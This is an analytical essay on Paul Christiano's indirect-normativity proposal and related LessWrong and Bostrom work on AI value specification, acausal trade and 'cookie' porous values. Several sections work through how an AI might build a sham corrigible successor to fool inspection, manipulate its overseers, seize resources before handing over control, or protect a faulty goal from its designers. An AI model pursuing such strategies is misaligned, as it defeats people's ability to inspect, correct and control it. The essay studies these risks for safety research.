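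### When the right person deliberates badly

If the search does find the volunteer, H faces a task no one has attempted, under conditions no one has lived in. One reader asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped, put in a box, and told to spend the rest of his life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. He might become resentful, fall mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite, and a simulation of him would feel the same way.

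The reader saw no easy way to prevent boredom or resentment in H, the simulated person. The designers can't simply cut out the parts of the brain responsible for these feelings. Entertainment might distract H from the question or change H's values. If the simulation ends as soon as H answers, H may be preoccupied with dying.

Christiano replied that this picture leaves out the pleasant surroundings and the colleagues that H could create with T. This reasonably answers the worry about loneliness, but H would have to do a great deal before anyone could help. Another reader pointed out that H would have to organize a whole society of simulated people, keep it productive, and prevent value drift, a gradual change in what someone cares about. H would also have to guard against drift in their own mind throughout. The reader thought this far too hard for one person.

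Christiano suggested that H could find colleagues by simulating worlds like Earth. Some of those worlds would contain terrible suffering, however, and one commenter argued that no moral person would create them. H could start with copies of their own mind instead, but the copies would share H's blind spots.

Small early decisions might have large effects. A reader compared designing one's entire environment to taking an untested psychedelic drug, because it could change a person's character substantially. Christiano pointed out that one of the first things H would realize, on finding an apparently infinite computer, is that the situation is hypothetical. He expected this discovery to change his own views about the moral importance of people in hypothetical situations. H might adopt such a view for good reasons or only because it is flattering, and the designers could not tell which from outside.

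A change of this kind could be disastrous if it made H favor the simulated people over us. One commenter raised the possibility that egoism is the right morality, or at least that human values have a large selfish component. After the scan, H's selfish wishes would concern H rather than the original volunteer. The simulated people might then choose an output that gets the AI to value them instead of the biological humans outside, and the AI could use the real world's resources to run happy copies of them. The commenter noted that Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition also has trouble with selfish values, because words like "me" must keep referring to the right person. Choosing an unselfish volunteer would reduce the danger, although H might become selfish after discovering that H's whole community exists only in a definition.

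H could also fail through self-indulgence. A reader imagined that H starts innocently by creating an attractive companion, and "things get worse from there". With complete control over the environment, H could produce any pleasure directly and postpone the task forever. This would have the same effect on the AI as freezing the terminal. A single lapse might be enough, because there may be nobody else to interrupt it.

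Some well-intentioned volunteers would not be capable enough for the task. One commenter, who welcomed the proposal, said that a village fool would fail and wondered how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. Ability matters most at the beginning. A volunteer who recruits more capable colleagues can hand them the hard problems, but it takes judgment to recognize such colleagues and avoid dangerous ones. H might also build an AI inside T to speed up the work. If that AI had the wrong goals, it could take over the deliberation and choose U itself.

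In a later exchange on LessWrong, participants debated whether designers should try to prevent such failures or leave them to H. One argued that H can foresee any problem we can, and could also run part of the deliberation in quarantine and watch it from outside, as we would like to do. A critic called this an almost fully general counterargument, since it answers every objection by assuming that a wiser version of ourselves will deal with it. H might not think of a particular problem, or might think of it only after changing in a way that made it seem unimportant. The critic suggested including many different people, but admitted that a larger group could go wrong through its own social pressures.

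The critic is more convincing about problems that damage H's judgment. If H can still reason normally, a warning from the designers before the scan would help with foreseeable mistakes such as freezing the terminal or building an unsafe AI. A warning about value drift is less useful, because someone whose values have drifted may regard the change as moral progress.

H could also reason carefully and still stop at the wrong answer. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares moral reflection to a search for the highest hill. A traveler who only walks uphill may stop on a lower hill and mistake it for the highest. Perhaps the right answer is so striking that almost any thinker would eventually notice it, but the essay treats this as too uncertain to bet the future on. A slightly wrong utility function can lead to very different results from the right one when a powerful AI maximizes it.

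### Outcomes that only look good

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong (2014) explains why the gap can become so large. He imagines an evil AI whose only freedom is to design future worlds and show them to a human inspector. If the inspector approves a world, it becomes real. The AI will design what Armstrong calls a siren world, which looks irresistibly attractive but contains terrible suffering where the inspector will not find it. Such a world might look strange at first, then seem to teach the inspector more and more about the meaning of goodness, confirming each new insight.

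Armstrong then argues that a search through all possible worlds can come across a siren world without any deceiver, because any siren world an evil AI could design is already among them. Siren worlds may be rarer than good ones, since they need both suffering and the machinery to conceal it. He therefore worries more about "marketing worlds", which are the worlds that do best at winning approval. A world full of puppets that always look happy would score higher than a good world, where people don't spend all their time proving to a hypothetical observer that they are happy. Adding more tests does not solve this, because the search will then favor worlds that are good at passing those tests too.

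The danger comes from choosing the world with the highest score. Suppose the inspector accepts one possible world in a hundred, and also accepts marketing worlds, which are one in a trillion.

| Way of choosing | Chance of getting a marketing world |
|---|---|
| Take the highest-scoring of all worlds | Certain |
| Take the highest-scoring of 1,000 random worlds | About 1 in a billion |
| Take any acceptable world at random | 1 in 10 billion |

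Armstrong therefore recommends less ambitious searches. A sample of a thousand random worlds might contain nothing very good, and he guesses that finding a good one could take at least a trillion. So he also suggests considering only the 2^25 (about 33 million) worlds that would follow from 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions. A marketing world is unlikely to be among so few. This approach fails if one of the decisions is to switch on an AI that itself tries to win the inspector's approval.

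Christiano's proposal inspired the idea of siren worlds, but the argument about them applies only to some of the ways H might use T. Armstrong's inspector has to judge a vast world by criteria much simpler than the world itself, whereas H can examine every part of a simulated world for as long as necessary, so it is harder to hide suffering from H. A marketing world is more dangerous because it can influence H's judgment without hiding anything. A commenter skeptical of Armstrong's argument said that a siren can't seduce people who lack the computing power to look at whole universes. H has that power, and would be at risk if H used it to search all possible worlds for the most appealing one.

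The definition of U doesn't require H to do this. H could work out some moral theory first, or accept the first satisfactory plan. But if H sets U by predicting what the outer AI will do and rating the result, the AI has an incentive to produce whatever H would rate highest, whether or not it is good. H could weaken this incentive by giving every acceptable result the same rating, since the AI would then gain nothing by making an acceptable world more seductive.

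H cannot take any such precaution in the search that defines H. That search tests programs only by whether they reproduce the recordings. A program whose agents imitate the volunteer passes because, as in a siren world, someone inside has worked out how to pass the test. The designers have to prevent this when they write the definition.

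## How a single number could lead an AI to replace itself

Even if the search finds the volunteer and H deliberates well, H cannot send instructions to the real world. The definition yields only a number between 0 and 1, so H can influence events only through what the outer AI believes about that number. Christiano described in the LessWrong discussion how he hoped this influence would work.

### What H would reward

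One participant argued that the designers should not require the AI's goal to be a real-valued utility function, since they might not yet know what kind of thing human values are. Christiano answered that in his approach the simulated people could do whatever they liked, including simulating the outer AI, and then output a number. He hoped this would let them control the AI's behavior in detail, for example by encouraging it to "thoroughly replace itself with a different sort of agent".

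On this plan, H decides what kind of agent ought to be acting in the real world, then uses T to model the outer AI and see what it does. If the AI hands control to an agent of that kind, H outputs a high number. Otherwise, it outputs a low one. The outer AI can't run this computation, but it can work out roughly how H would behave. It therefore builds such an agent and hands over control, because it expects doing so to lead to a higher number.

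The participant doubted that something as simple as a real number could express how the AI's possible actions compare. The participant also thought it impossible to draw a self-contained map of the world from inside a definition, because the solution has to include the process of making observations. The plan answers the first doubt, since the number does not have to describe the world or express a theory of value, just as a teacher can mark an essay without a formula for good essays. The doubt about observations is harder to answer. H starts from a brain scan and does not know what has happened since, or what the AI is seeing. H could simulate many worlds in which someone made that scan and built that AI, and set the number to the AI's average performance across them. If our world had a weight of 1 per cent in the average, good behavior here could raise the number by at most 0.01. That would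 still motivate an AI that cares only about the number, but only if H included our world, or one very like it, among the simulations.

The AI also receives no blueprint for its successor, so it has to predict which designs H would accept. Suppose it considers three. It gives a probability of 0.02 that H would accept a successor that maximizes smiles, and 0.4 for one that acts on the AI's own theory of human ethics. It gives 0.8 for one that carries out its makers' requests and is corrigible, meaning that it lets them correct it or shut it down. The AI picks the corrigible successor. It doesn't need to have solved ethics to do this, only to predict that careful people would prefer a machine they can correct. The case for a crude specification is strongest here, since a rough belief about H could be enough to select a successor that leaves the hard questions to people. Controlling the AI "in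 detail" would require it to predict H much more precisely.

### Why goal preservation does not prevent it

Suppose the AI has chosen a successor and is deciding whether to hand over control. It gives a probability of 0.7 to the hypothesis that the number is 1 if it replaces itself and 0 if it does not. It gives the other 0.3 to the hypothesis that the number is 0.5 either way, perhaps because H never modeled the AI. These figures are invented, but they show how the AI would compare its options:

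Replace: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

Stay: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

The AI replaces itself because it judges the rewrite by its present utility function, U, and U favors the rewrite. The same standard normally leads an AI to preserve its goals. A paperclip agent rejects the goal of human welfare because a successor with that goal would not keep making paperclips. U doesn't require a successor that keeps pursuing it. If H's output depends only on whether the AI hands over control, a successor with no knowledge of U cannot lower that output. If H's output also depends on how the successor behaves over the following centuries, the AI has a reason to choose one that will keep behaving well by H's standards.

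The incentive resembles the steelworks offer, in which the paperclip agent gives up its goal in return for more paperclips. One participant described Christiano's plan as a trade. But the steelworks owners can break their promise after the rewrite, when nobody is left who wants the paperclips. The AI has to judge in advance what H will output, and it will not replace itself if it expects H to break the bargain.

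Let *r* be the probability the AI assigns to H outputting 1 for replacement and 0 for staying, and *s* the probability it assigns to H doing the opposite. In all other cases the number is 0.5 either way. Replacing then beats staying by exactly *r* − *s*.

| *r* | *s* | Probability of 0.5 either way | Replace | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
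| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Doubt about whether H pays any attention to the AI narrows the gap but never reverses the choice. Even if *r* is 0.01, the AI replaces itself as long as *s* is lower. But when *r* is that small, a probability of 0.02 for the opposite hypothesis is enough to keep the AI as it is. The AI could have reasons to take that hypothesis seriously. H might distrust any successor built by a machine that does not care about people. Or the search might have found agents from another universe who would rather deal with a maximizer they understand.

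As a third option, the AI might build a sham successor that looks corrigible but keeps working to raise U. If H could not tell the difference, the sham would also score 0.85, and the AI would have no reason to prefer a truly corrigible successor. But H can stop the simulation and examine the successor's code for as long as necessary. If the AI thinks that H would detect the sham nine times out of ten and output 0, the sham scores only 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22.

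### How a choice can affect a fixed computation

These calculations assume that the AI's choice affects U. But U is the result of a fixed computation, so the AI's actions can't physically change H's output, just as no one can change a digit of pi.

The connection is a logical dependence, meaning that a computation's result depends on an agent's choice because the computation models the agent. Two calculators of the same design show the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. Likewise, if the outer AI's program chooses to hand over control in a given situation, an accurate model of that program inside H makes the same choice in the same situation, and H outputs 1.

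Whether an agent acts on this relation depends on its decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would physically cause. Suppose such an AI thinks there is a 0.6 probability that H's model of it hands over control. It then expects a U of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57 whether it replaces itself or stays. Its action can't affect H's computation, so it would be indifferent between the two options whatever reward H promised.

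An agent that follows updateless decision theory instead treats its decision as determining what its program does wherever the program runs, including inside H's computation. So when it considers replacing itself, it supposes that the model also hands over control. This restores the figures of 0.85 and 0.15.

A causal AI might still replace itself if it could not tell whether it was the outer AI or the model, because the model's action does cause H's output. If it considers both equally likely, replacing itself scores 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.71, and staying scores 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.36. This uncertainty would arise only if H simulated the AI in full detail, because if H merely reasoned about the AI, there would be no duplicate for it to mistake itself for.

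Uncertainty of this kind could also mislead the AI. Christiano worried that an AI that assumes its surroundings are drawn from the universal prior may conclude that it is living in a simulation. If it suspected the simulator of perverse motives, it might interpret what it sees very differently. He expected a proper formulation of updateless decision theory to avoid the problem. One suggestion was to let the AI ask H which prior to use. The critic who had challenged Christiano about numbers replied that nobody knows what the prior should cover, or even whether probabilities are the right tool. The AI would therefore need starting principles that are good enough to work with but open to fundamental correction.

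### What the AI has to prove about itself

*Notion of preference in ambient control*, a LessWrong post, describes an exact version of such an agent. The agent is a program that tries to prove theorems of the form "if A = X, then the utility is *u*", where A is its own action. It then performs the X for which it has proved the highest utility. The axioms that define the action and the axioms that define the utility generally do not refer to each other, so the agent has to discover the connection. In Christiano's case, the agent would have to prove that H's computation contains a model of the agent's program.

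The agent must not prove which action it will take before it has finished comparing its options. Suppose staying would give a utility of 0.6 and replacement 0.2, and the agent has already proved that it will stay. A false premise implies anything, so the agent can now prove "if A = replace, then the utility is 1". That beats 0.6, so it replaces itself. But then its proof that it would stay was wrong, which cannot happen if its reasoning is sound. A sound agent of this design therefore cannot know its own action while it is still comparing options. An agent with unsound reasoning could give up control for no reason.

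A real AI could not prove much about H, so it would have to use probabilities. It would then need a sensible way to assign a probability to "U would be 1 if I replaced myself", even if it was nearly certain that it would not replace itself. Christiano's mechanism depends on decision theory and on logical uncertainty, which is the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that one has not proved or refuted. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists both as research topics.

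H and the AI also have to avoid an endless regress. If each simulated the other, the simulations would nest forever and never finish, even on T. *Acausal normalcy*, an essay about agreements between parties that reason about each other, points out that arguments and formal proofs can nest without this problem. Christiano's outer AI is far too small to simulate H, so it has to rely on general arguments about what people like H would do. Those arguments take finite time, so H can follow the AI's reasoning to the end.

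The AI must also be a program that T can run, which rules out AIXI, the theoretical agent that some readers had in mind. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments. If T is an ordinary Turing machine, H could not simulate AIXI. AIXI also would not consider any hypothesis in which its environment contains an exact copy of AIXI.

The definition in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* would avoid much of this difficulty. It gives each action its own score, U′(*a*), so the AI can compare U′(replace) with U′(stay) without asking whether its choice affects either number. H would only have to judge the two actions, not model the AI's decision. Christiano admitted that leaving decision theory to the reflection process "feels like a bit of a cheat", though he thought the feeling was an illusion. For self-replacement, this approach seems to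 be an improvement, but it requires the designers to specify how to describe an action to H. U doesn't require this because it takes no input.

### Who controls whom

One participant saw a danger in the dependence Christiano relied on. If the AI's choices influence what H does, the AI might use that influence to make H output a definition that is easy to maximize. On reflection, the participant considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of object H is supposed to output.

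The AI can't send H messages, but H would be watching what it does. The AI might adopt a policy of wrecking its surroundings unless it expects H to output 1 unconditionally. After watching the AI wreck one simulated world after another, H might give in. Armstrong describes a similar incentive in agents that learn their values by asking people. Such an agent judges a question by its current values, so it may avoid asking the question or word it to get a different answer.

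Another participant answered that the AI cannot control a program that does not listen to it. People who discuss AI safety often imagine keeping a dangerous AI in a box so that it can't influence anyone outside. This participant thought the simulated people needed the reverse, a way to keep the AI out of their deliberation. They should take no input and output their result blindly. They should also not run a model of the outer AI, for the same reason that they should not run any other unfriendly AI. The participant saw no additional problem, since the simulated people have to avoid running unfriendly AIs anyway.

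If H outputs a single number and never considers the AI, U is the same whatever the AI does, so the AI has no reason to replace itself or do anything else. Other participants thought this problem prompted a reply they attributed to Christiano, that once the simulated people are powerful enough, they let the AI in because this is how they control it. On this view, it makes no real difference whether they model the AI themselves or output a utility function that refers to it.

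The participant who wanted to keep the AI out then drew a distinction. The AI is supposed to control the utility value, but it should not control the researchers who prepare the definition of that value. Let *V* be the rule that turns the AI's behavior A into a number, so that

U = *V*(A).

If H chooses *V* before looking at A, the AI can raise U only by behaving in ways that *V* scores highly. If H looks at A first, the AI's behavior can also affect which *V* H chooses, so the AI can bargain over *V*. Both procedures end in a single number and allow H to reward the AI for replacing itself.

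Another commenter thought Christiano would treat this separation as a safety heuristic, which the simulated people could drop once they knew enough theory to do so safely. They might then partially simulate the AI, or reason about what it would do under various rules, before choosing one. Christiano had also pointed out that the simulated people can watch the AI reason about them when they decide how to reward it. They could output 0 if they caught it trying to manipulate them.

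H has most of the advantages over an AI that tries to manipulate it. T is unlimited and the AI's hardware is not, so H can predict the AI exactly, while the AI has only rough beliefs about H and would struggle to design behavior that changed H's mind. The AI also gains from manipulation only if it expects a higher number than honest replacement would bring. In the first example, honest replacement scores 0.85, so a manipulative policy that yields either 1 or 0 must be more than 85 per cent likely to work. If H demanded a perfect successor and honest replacement scored only 0.2, manipulation would be much more attractive. As with marketing worlds, H can weaken the incentive by giving the full score to any acceptable successor.

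It still seems wiser for H to settle the rule first. H loses little, because the rule can be as detailed as H likes and can include a penalty for manipulation. H could also test it on models of weaker AIs before applying it to the real one. Watching a very capable AI think exposes H to whatever that AI has worked out about persuasion. But the designers cannot enforce this order. They can only advise the volunteer before the scan and trust H not to drop the precaution too soon.

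### Handing over control directly

The participant with the simpler scheme wanted to write self-replacement into the goal itself. The AI would hand the world over to a team of uploads, simulated copies of real researchers, who would design a friendly AI before the handover. Because the handover is the goal, the scheme needs no number to reward it, and the AI's decision theory does not have to count logical dependence.

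The participant called this the third plan that might plausibly succeed. The first was to build a friendly AI before anyone can emulate a human brain, and the second was to make sure that a friendly-AI project dominates once brain emulation arrives. The new plan appeared strictly easier than the first, unless it required a full solution to friendliness. The participant thought it probably would, as almost any plan would. The AI's drives to acquire resources and protect itself would do their damage early and would not persist after the handover. The uploads would then work out human values.

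Christiano said the same line of thought had led him to his own proposal, but he found it hard to define an AI that "yields control". The designers would have to specify exactly what it means for a program to control the world. An AI might satisfy a careless definition by giving the uploads' program formal authority over a world the AI had already emptied, or by connecting the program to machines that do nothing important. The participant said the general goal was for the uploads' decisions to control the world, but admitted to seeing neither a way to achieve this nor a reason it couldn't be done. Christiano suggested that his own proposal was the default way to try.

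Christiano's version avoids the definition of a handover that the simpler scheme requires from its designers, because H can look at a supposed handover and judge whether it is real. But the AI has to predict that judgment, so it needs to make better predictions than it would under the simpler scheme.

### Damage before the handover

Both schemes risk producing what the same participant called an "eventually-Friendly" AI, which may do great damage before it understands its own goal. An ordinary friendly AI may also begin by collecting resources that are useful for almost any goal, but it becomes more likely to do so when it is less certain what its goal requires.

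*Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, a LessWrong post, raises this worry about Christiano's proposal. The post groups it with designs that use the minds of human philosophers as a black box, so the builders don't have to understand what doing philosophy involves. Such an AI seems to need superhuman power before it can solve its philosophical problems. The builders would then have no safe way to test it, and it is unclear what would keep it from causing a disaster before it became philosophically competent.

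One commenter replied that a powerful AI will protect a definition it can't yet evaluate, because it can predict that it will do better by that definition if it preserves the definition and eventually learns what the definition requires. The AI's power would thus deal with outside threats, and a correct definition would make the AI safe in the end. The builders could leave all the remaining problems to the people inside the definition.

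The commenter accepted that the AI would probably use the Earth for something else in the meantime, and proposed that the goal refer to the state of the Earth at a recent moment, so that the AI would have a reason to record that state before destroying it. This would preserve information about the people alive today, but few of them would consider themselves saved.

The reply also depends on the definition being right. If it contains a mistake, such as a way for H to freeze the terminal, an AI that preserves its goals will protect the faulty definition even from its designers. The commenter suggested testing the scheme by studying the black box in the usual way once people had developed brain emulation themselves, and by checking the AI on simpler boxes that they understood. That might work for the scheme with real uploads, but not for Christiano's H, whom nobody can run. The post's author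 also doubted that builders could safely wait, since crude emulations or brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before accurate emulations. The commenter agreed that waiting was risky but saw no realistic plan without it.

Self-replacement is a better reply, because the AI may not need to understand its whole goal before it hands over control. In the first example, it scores 0.85 by replacing itself immediately. It would still expect 0.85 if it learned in advance which hypothesis was true, so it gains nothing by seizing computers to study U first.

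This changes when the AI's beliefs are more evenly divided. In the last row of the table, *r* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4, and the best immediate choice scores 0.55. An AI that learned the truth first could expect 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The gain of 0.30 gives it a strong reason to acquire resources and delay choosing.

H could discourage the delay by outputting 0 whenever the AI seizes resources to study. Suppose the AI thinks there is an even chance that H would do this if H models it at all. Studying first then scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50, which is less than the 0.55 it can get without seizing anything. But an AI must already know something about H to expect the penalty, and an AI that understands people poorly is the one most likely to do harm.

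### What the mechanism requires

For a single number to make the AI replace itself with a friendly successor, all of the following would have to be true:

- The definition selects the volunteer, and H forms a sound view of which agents should act in the real world.
- H can find the outer AI, or a close enough match, among the worlds that T simulates, and the AI is a program that T can run.
- The AI's decision theory counts logical dependence, or the AI thinks it might be the model inside H's computation.
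- The AI can connect U with human beings, which the hash objection calls into question, and it can do so before it becomes powerful.
- The AI considers H more likely to reward replacement than to punish it.
- The AI can predict which successors H would accept, and can build one of them.
- No other option open to the AI, such as a sham successor, manipulating H or seizing resources to study U, has a higher expected score.
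- H actually gives the high number to an AI that replaces itself, and does not let the AI bargain down the standard.
- The handover is complete, so that no backup copy or half-finished project goes on trying to raise U.

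## Trade with other agents as a substitute for exact values

Christiano's outer AI controls what happens in our world but cares only about the number that H outputs. H controls that number and cares about our world but cannot act in it, so each has something the other wants. If an AI with no regard for people would treat them well in exchange for something else, its designers might not need to give it the right values.

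### Trade without communication

*Acausal Trade*, a reference article on LessWrong, describes an exchange in which two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. The agents may be unable to communicate, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists.

The idea grew out of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Douglas Hofstadter coined "superrationality" to describe players reaching the better result because each knows that the others reason the same way. In his example, twenty strangers may each ask for a billion dollars. If exactly one asks, that person gets the money, and otherwise nobody does. If they all follow the same policy, the best one is to ask with a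 probability of one in twenty, which gives a 38 per cent chance that someone wins.

Unlike superrational players, who resemble one another, agents in acausal trade can have different designs and goals, and each may have to estimate how likely it is that a suitable partner exists. In the article's example, one agent's goal requires time and another's requires space. Suppose that each agent is equally likely to end up in a universe rich in time or one rich in space. The time agent achieves 10 units of its goal in a time-rich universe and 1 in a space-rich one, so on its own it expects 5.5. If each agent instead runs the other's program whenever its universe suits the other better, the time agent expects 5 units from its own universe and 5 from its partner's. If it assigns only a probability *p* to having a partner that reciprocates, it expects 5 + 5*p*, so the trade is worthwhile when *p* is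 above 0.1.

The space agent's partner acts on a prediction of what the space agent's program will do, and a good prediction accounts for any plan to accept help and give none. The trade therefore relies on the same logical dependence as Christiano's mechanism. The trade fails if either agent predicts badly, or if the weaker one can do nothing the stronger one values.

### An AI that behaves well for pay

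In the 2012 discussion, a commenter suggested viewing Christiano's proposal as an acausal trade. In this trade, the AI turns our world into a utopia, and in exchange the simulated people make the computation output a high number.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea of trading with unfriendly AIs to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. In Nelson's scheme, known as AI deterrence, a friendly AI simulates unfriendly ones and rewards those that share their world with humans. An unfriendly AI that can't tell whether it is in such a simulation then has a reason to share.

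A LessWrong post compares trade between AIs in different possible worlds to a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A stranger tosses a coin and asks you for $100. The stranger would have paid you far more if the coin had landed the other way, but only if you are someone who would hand over the $100 now. Similarly, an unfriendly AI might give up a small part of its world because a friendly AI would repay it in a possible world where people succeeded in building one. The post concludes that an unfriendly AI would be much better than a disaster that leaves no AI behind.

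The 2012 commenter pointed out that these discussions assumed humane values would get only a small share of the unfriendly AI's world. A careful choice of the AI's utility function and decision algorithm might give humane values almost the entire universe. The commenter called such an AI an "Instrumentally Friendly AI" and thought people might want to build one deliberately.

The share could be so large because Christiano's AI has no use for galaxies except to learn about U or to influence it. It can therefore hand them all over if it expects H to reward that, whereas a paperclip maximizer loses paperclips with every galaxy it gives up. H loses nothing by outputting a high number.

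Such an AI does not have to adopt aligned goals, but if it keeps its original goal, it has no reason to go on treating people well once it believes this no longer affects the number. H could deal with this by demanding that the AI replace itself.

### Bostrom's Hail Mary

In Christiano's proposal, the designers have to define the trading partner exactly. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) instead considers partners that may already exist, AIs built by other civilizations elsewhere in a very large universe. Bostrom wants a goal that makes our AI follow their lead, in the hope that some of them have values close to ours. The Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed, presented the idea as a possible fallback in case people need to control an AI before they are confident that they can.

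In the original version, our AI would copy the physical structures that it believes alien superintelligences build. It would rarely know these structures exactly, so the designers would have to define what counts as a close copy. To us, a large human is more similar to a small human than to a cylinder of the large human's size and mass, but a crude physical measure could rank the cylinder as more similar. The designers would also need to express space, time and matter in code.

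Another version avoids copying. Our AI would work out how an alien AI would respond if it received a message describing our AI and asking for a program to run. The alien might supply a program that carries out what humanity would want on reflection, or one that serves only the alien. This version requires a way to pick out superintelligent agents in our AI's model of the world, and an exact definition of what they would do in a situation that never arises. In a simpler variant, our AI looks for signals that aliens have actually created for such an AI to find. But aliens who know little about us could do little for the particular people on Earth, and they might waste resources competing to send the most signals.

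Bostrom's new idea is to give the AI a "porous" value, which, like a sponge, takes up a lot of space but leaves room for other things. For example, the AI might want every Hubble volume, a region about as large as the part of the universe we can observe, to contain one "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. It can easily make the cookie in its own region but can't reach the others. Alien AIs can make the rest using almost none of their resources, and in return our AI gives them some influence over what it does here.

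Some simple goals can't be advanced by a distant trading partner. One writer on acausal trade gives the example of an agent that wants a network in which every node knows the name of every other node. The partner could only build a second network, which would not be connected to the first.

Cookies also let aliens help people they know nothing about. An alien AI that wanted to help our civilization could use its influence to have our AI look after the people around it, since our AI would know who those people were.

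### What makes a good cookie

Bostrom lists five requirements.

| The cookie should be | Reason |
|---|---|
| Cheap for a superintelligence to build | Its cost comes out of the gains from trade |
| Easy for us to program | People may need it before they can define anything better |
| Hard for another human-level civilization to discover | Such a civilization might make cookies but could not deliver what a superintelligence can |
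| Easy for another superintelligence to discover | Otherwise no partner would know what to make |
| Unlikely to arise as a side effect of other work | Our AI has no reason to pay for cookies that would exist anyway |

The requirements about discovery are in tension, but aliens do not have to identify the cookie exactly. If each guess takes no more resources to make than a floppy disk, a superintelligence could easily make 10^24 different cookies, while a civilization like ours could not. Bostrom does not offer a recipe, but he suggests looking for a somewhat obscure Schelling point, an option that separate parties choose because each expects the others to choose it.

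He does explain why the human genome would fail as a cookie meant to be makeable only by AIs from human-like civilizations. Those AIs would look up their own makers' DNA, but in a small universe, probably nobody else has our DNA. A universe large enough to contain another civilization with our genome would also contain civilizations with almost every other plausible genome, many of which would build AIs that want their own genome as a cookie. An alien AI could then make nearly any genome and expect some AI to want it, so the recipe would not favor partners with an origin like ours.

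### The formula and the galaxies

A designer can combine a porous value with another goal. Let U1 be the utility function that the designer hopes is right, and let U2 be a number between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of alien AIs that have built a cookie. Bostrom suggests giving the AI the utility

U = U1(1 + γU2) + εU2 if U1 ≥ 0,

U = U1(1 + γ − γU2) + εU2 if U1 < 0.

Here U is the utility of Bostrom's AI, not Christiano's number. The weight γ sets how much cookies matter, and ε is a tiny number that gives the AI a reason to want cookies even when U1 is zero. Suppose γ is 0.1. If U1 is 100, raising U2 from 0 to 1 raises U from 100 to 110. If U1 is −100, the first line would make cookies harmful, because the same increase in U2 would lower U from −100 to −110. With the second line, it raises U from −110 to −100.

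The porous value is insurance against a mistake in U1. Suppose the designers intend U1 to represent what humanity would want on reflection, but they accidentally produce a paperclip maximizer. Cookies still give that AI a reason to please aliens, and some of those aliens may care about people.

Bostrom illustrates the size of the benefit with an AI that controls 10^11 galaxies. He says that with γ = 0.1 it would give up as many as 10^9 of them to persuade 1 per cent of alien AIs to build a cookie, if none would have done so otherwise. The formula gives a smaller number. Take U1 to be the number of galaxies used for paperclips and ignore ε. Without the trade, U is 10^11. If the AI gives up *x* galaxies and U2 rises to 0.01,

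U = (10^11 − *x*)(1 + 0.1 × 0.01) = (10^11 − *x*) × 1.001.

The two are equal when *x* = 10^11 × (1 − 1/1.001), which is about 10^8. Bostrom's figure is therefore ten times too high, and the error carries through the rest of his example.

| Step | Bostrom's figure | Figure from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies the AI would give up | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Alien AIs capture 1% of this surplus | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
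| 1% of those AIs have any human-friendly values | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Those values have 1% of the decision power in such AIs | 1,000 | 100 |

His figure would be about right if γ were 1. It would also be right if U1 grew only with the tenth root of the number of galaxies, but the paperclip maximizer in his example would ordinarily value twice as many galaxies twice as much.

The correction does little harm to Bostrom's argument, which relies on many human values being resource-satiable, meaning that beyond some point further resources add little. A hundred galaxies would be far more than everyone alive could use. But under a theory that counts every additional happy life equally, the insurance is worth very little, because a hundred galaxies out of 10^11 is only a billionth of what was available.

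The three factors of 1 per cent matter more than the arithmetic slip, because Bostrom chose them only for illustration. If each were 0.1 per cent, a tenth of a galaxy would remain, which could still contain billions of stars. If no trading partner cared about people, nothing would remain, however large γ was.

Adding U2 as insurance also sacrifices fairly little when the designers get U1 right. Even if trade could raise U2 from 0 to 1, an AI whose U1 grew in proportion to its galaxies would give up at most 1 − 1/1.1 of them, or about 9 per cent. Bostrom therefore recommends "utility diversification", which combines several plausible goals instead of relying on one. He adds that the designers must leave out any component that could be evil, so that dilution is the worst they risk.

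### Keeping the incentives in order

The definition of U2 has to preserve the AI's incentive to trade. Suppose U2 is the fraction of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie, but only one volume in 10^200 contains a superintelligence. Trade could then raise U2 by at most 10^−200, and the AI would not give up even an atom for so small a gain.

Using the fraction of superintelligences that build a cookie avoids this problem but encourages an alien AI to make copies of itself, since each copy would count. The aliens might spend as much on this competition as they could gain from it. Bostrom proposes counting only superintelligences that originated independently. An alien AI would then benefit from preventing others from arising, though distance would usually make that impossible. He also considers excluding any AI that our own AI could have affected, so that ours has no incentive to interfere.

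Having too many partners is also a problem, because each one's share of influence shrinks until it is worth no more than the cookie. Bostrom would restrict the trade to a catchment area containing, say, the *N* closest AIs. If many other AIs also want cookies, ours might get the cookies it wants without giving anything in return, because aliens are already making them for those other AIs. He would therefore count only cookies that aliens build specifically to trade with our AI. One test is whether they would have built fewer cookies of that type if our AI had wanted a different type.

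These repairs add concepts that are much harder to define than the cookie, which may be only a file. The designers have to specify what a superintelligence is, when one has originated independently, and what aliens would have done if our AI had wanted something else. Christiano needs to define only a brain and a computer, so a working version of Bostrom's scheme might be harder to write down than U, even though its basic idea is simpler.

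### Whether the trades would happen

An AI that follows causal decision theory would not make Bostrom's trade, because it would treat U2 as fixed. For any fixed U2, the formula ranks positive values of U1 in the same order as before, so the AI would behave almost as if it had no porous value. The insurance would then provide no benefit, though it would also do no harm.

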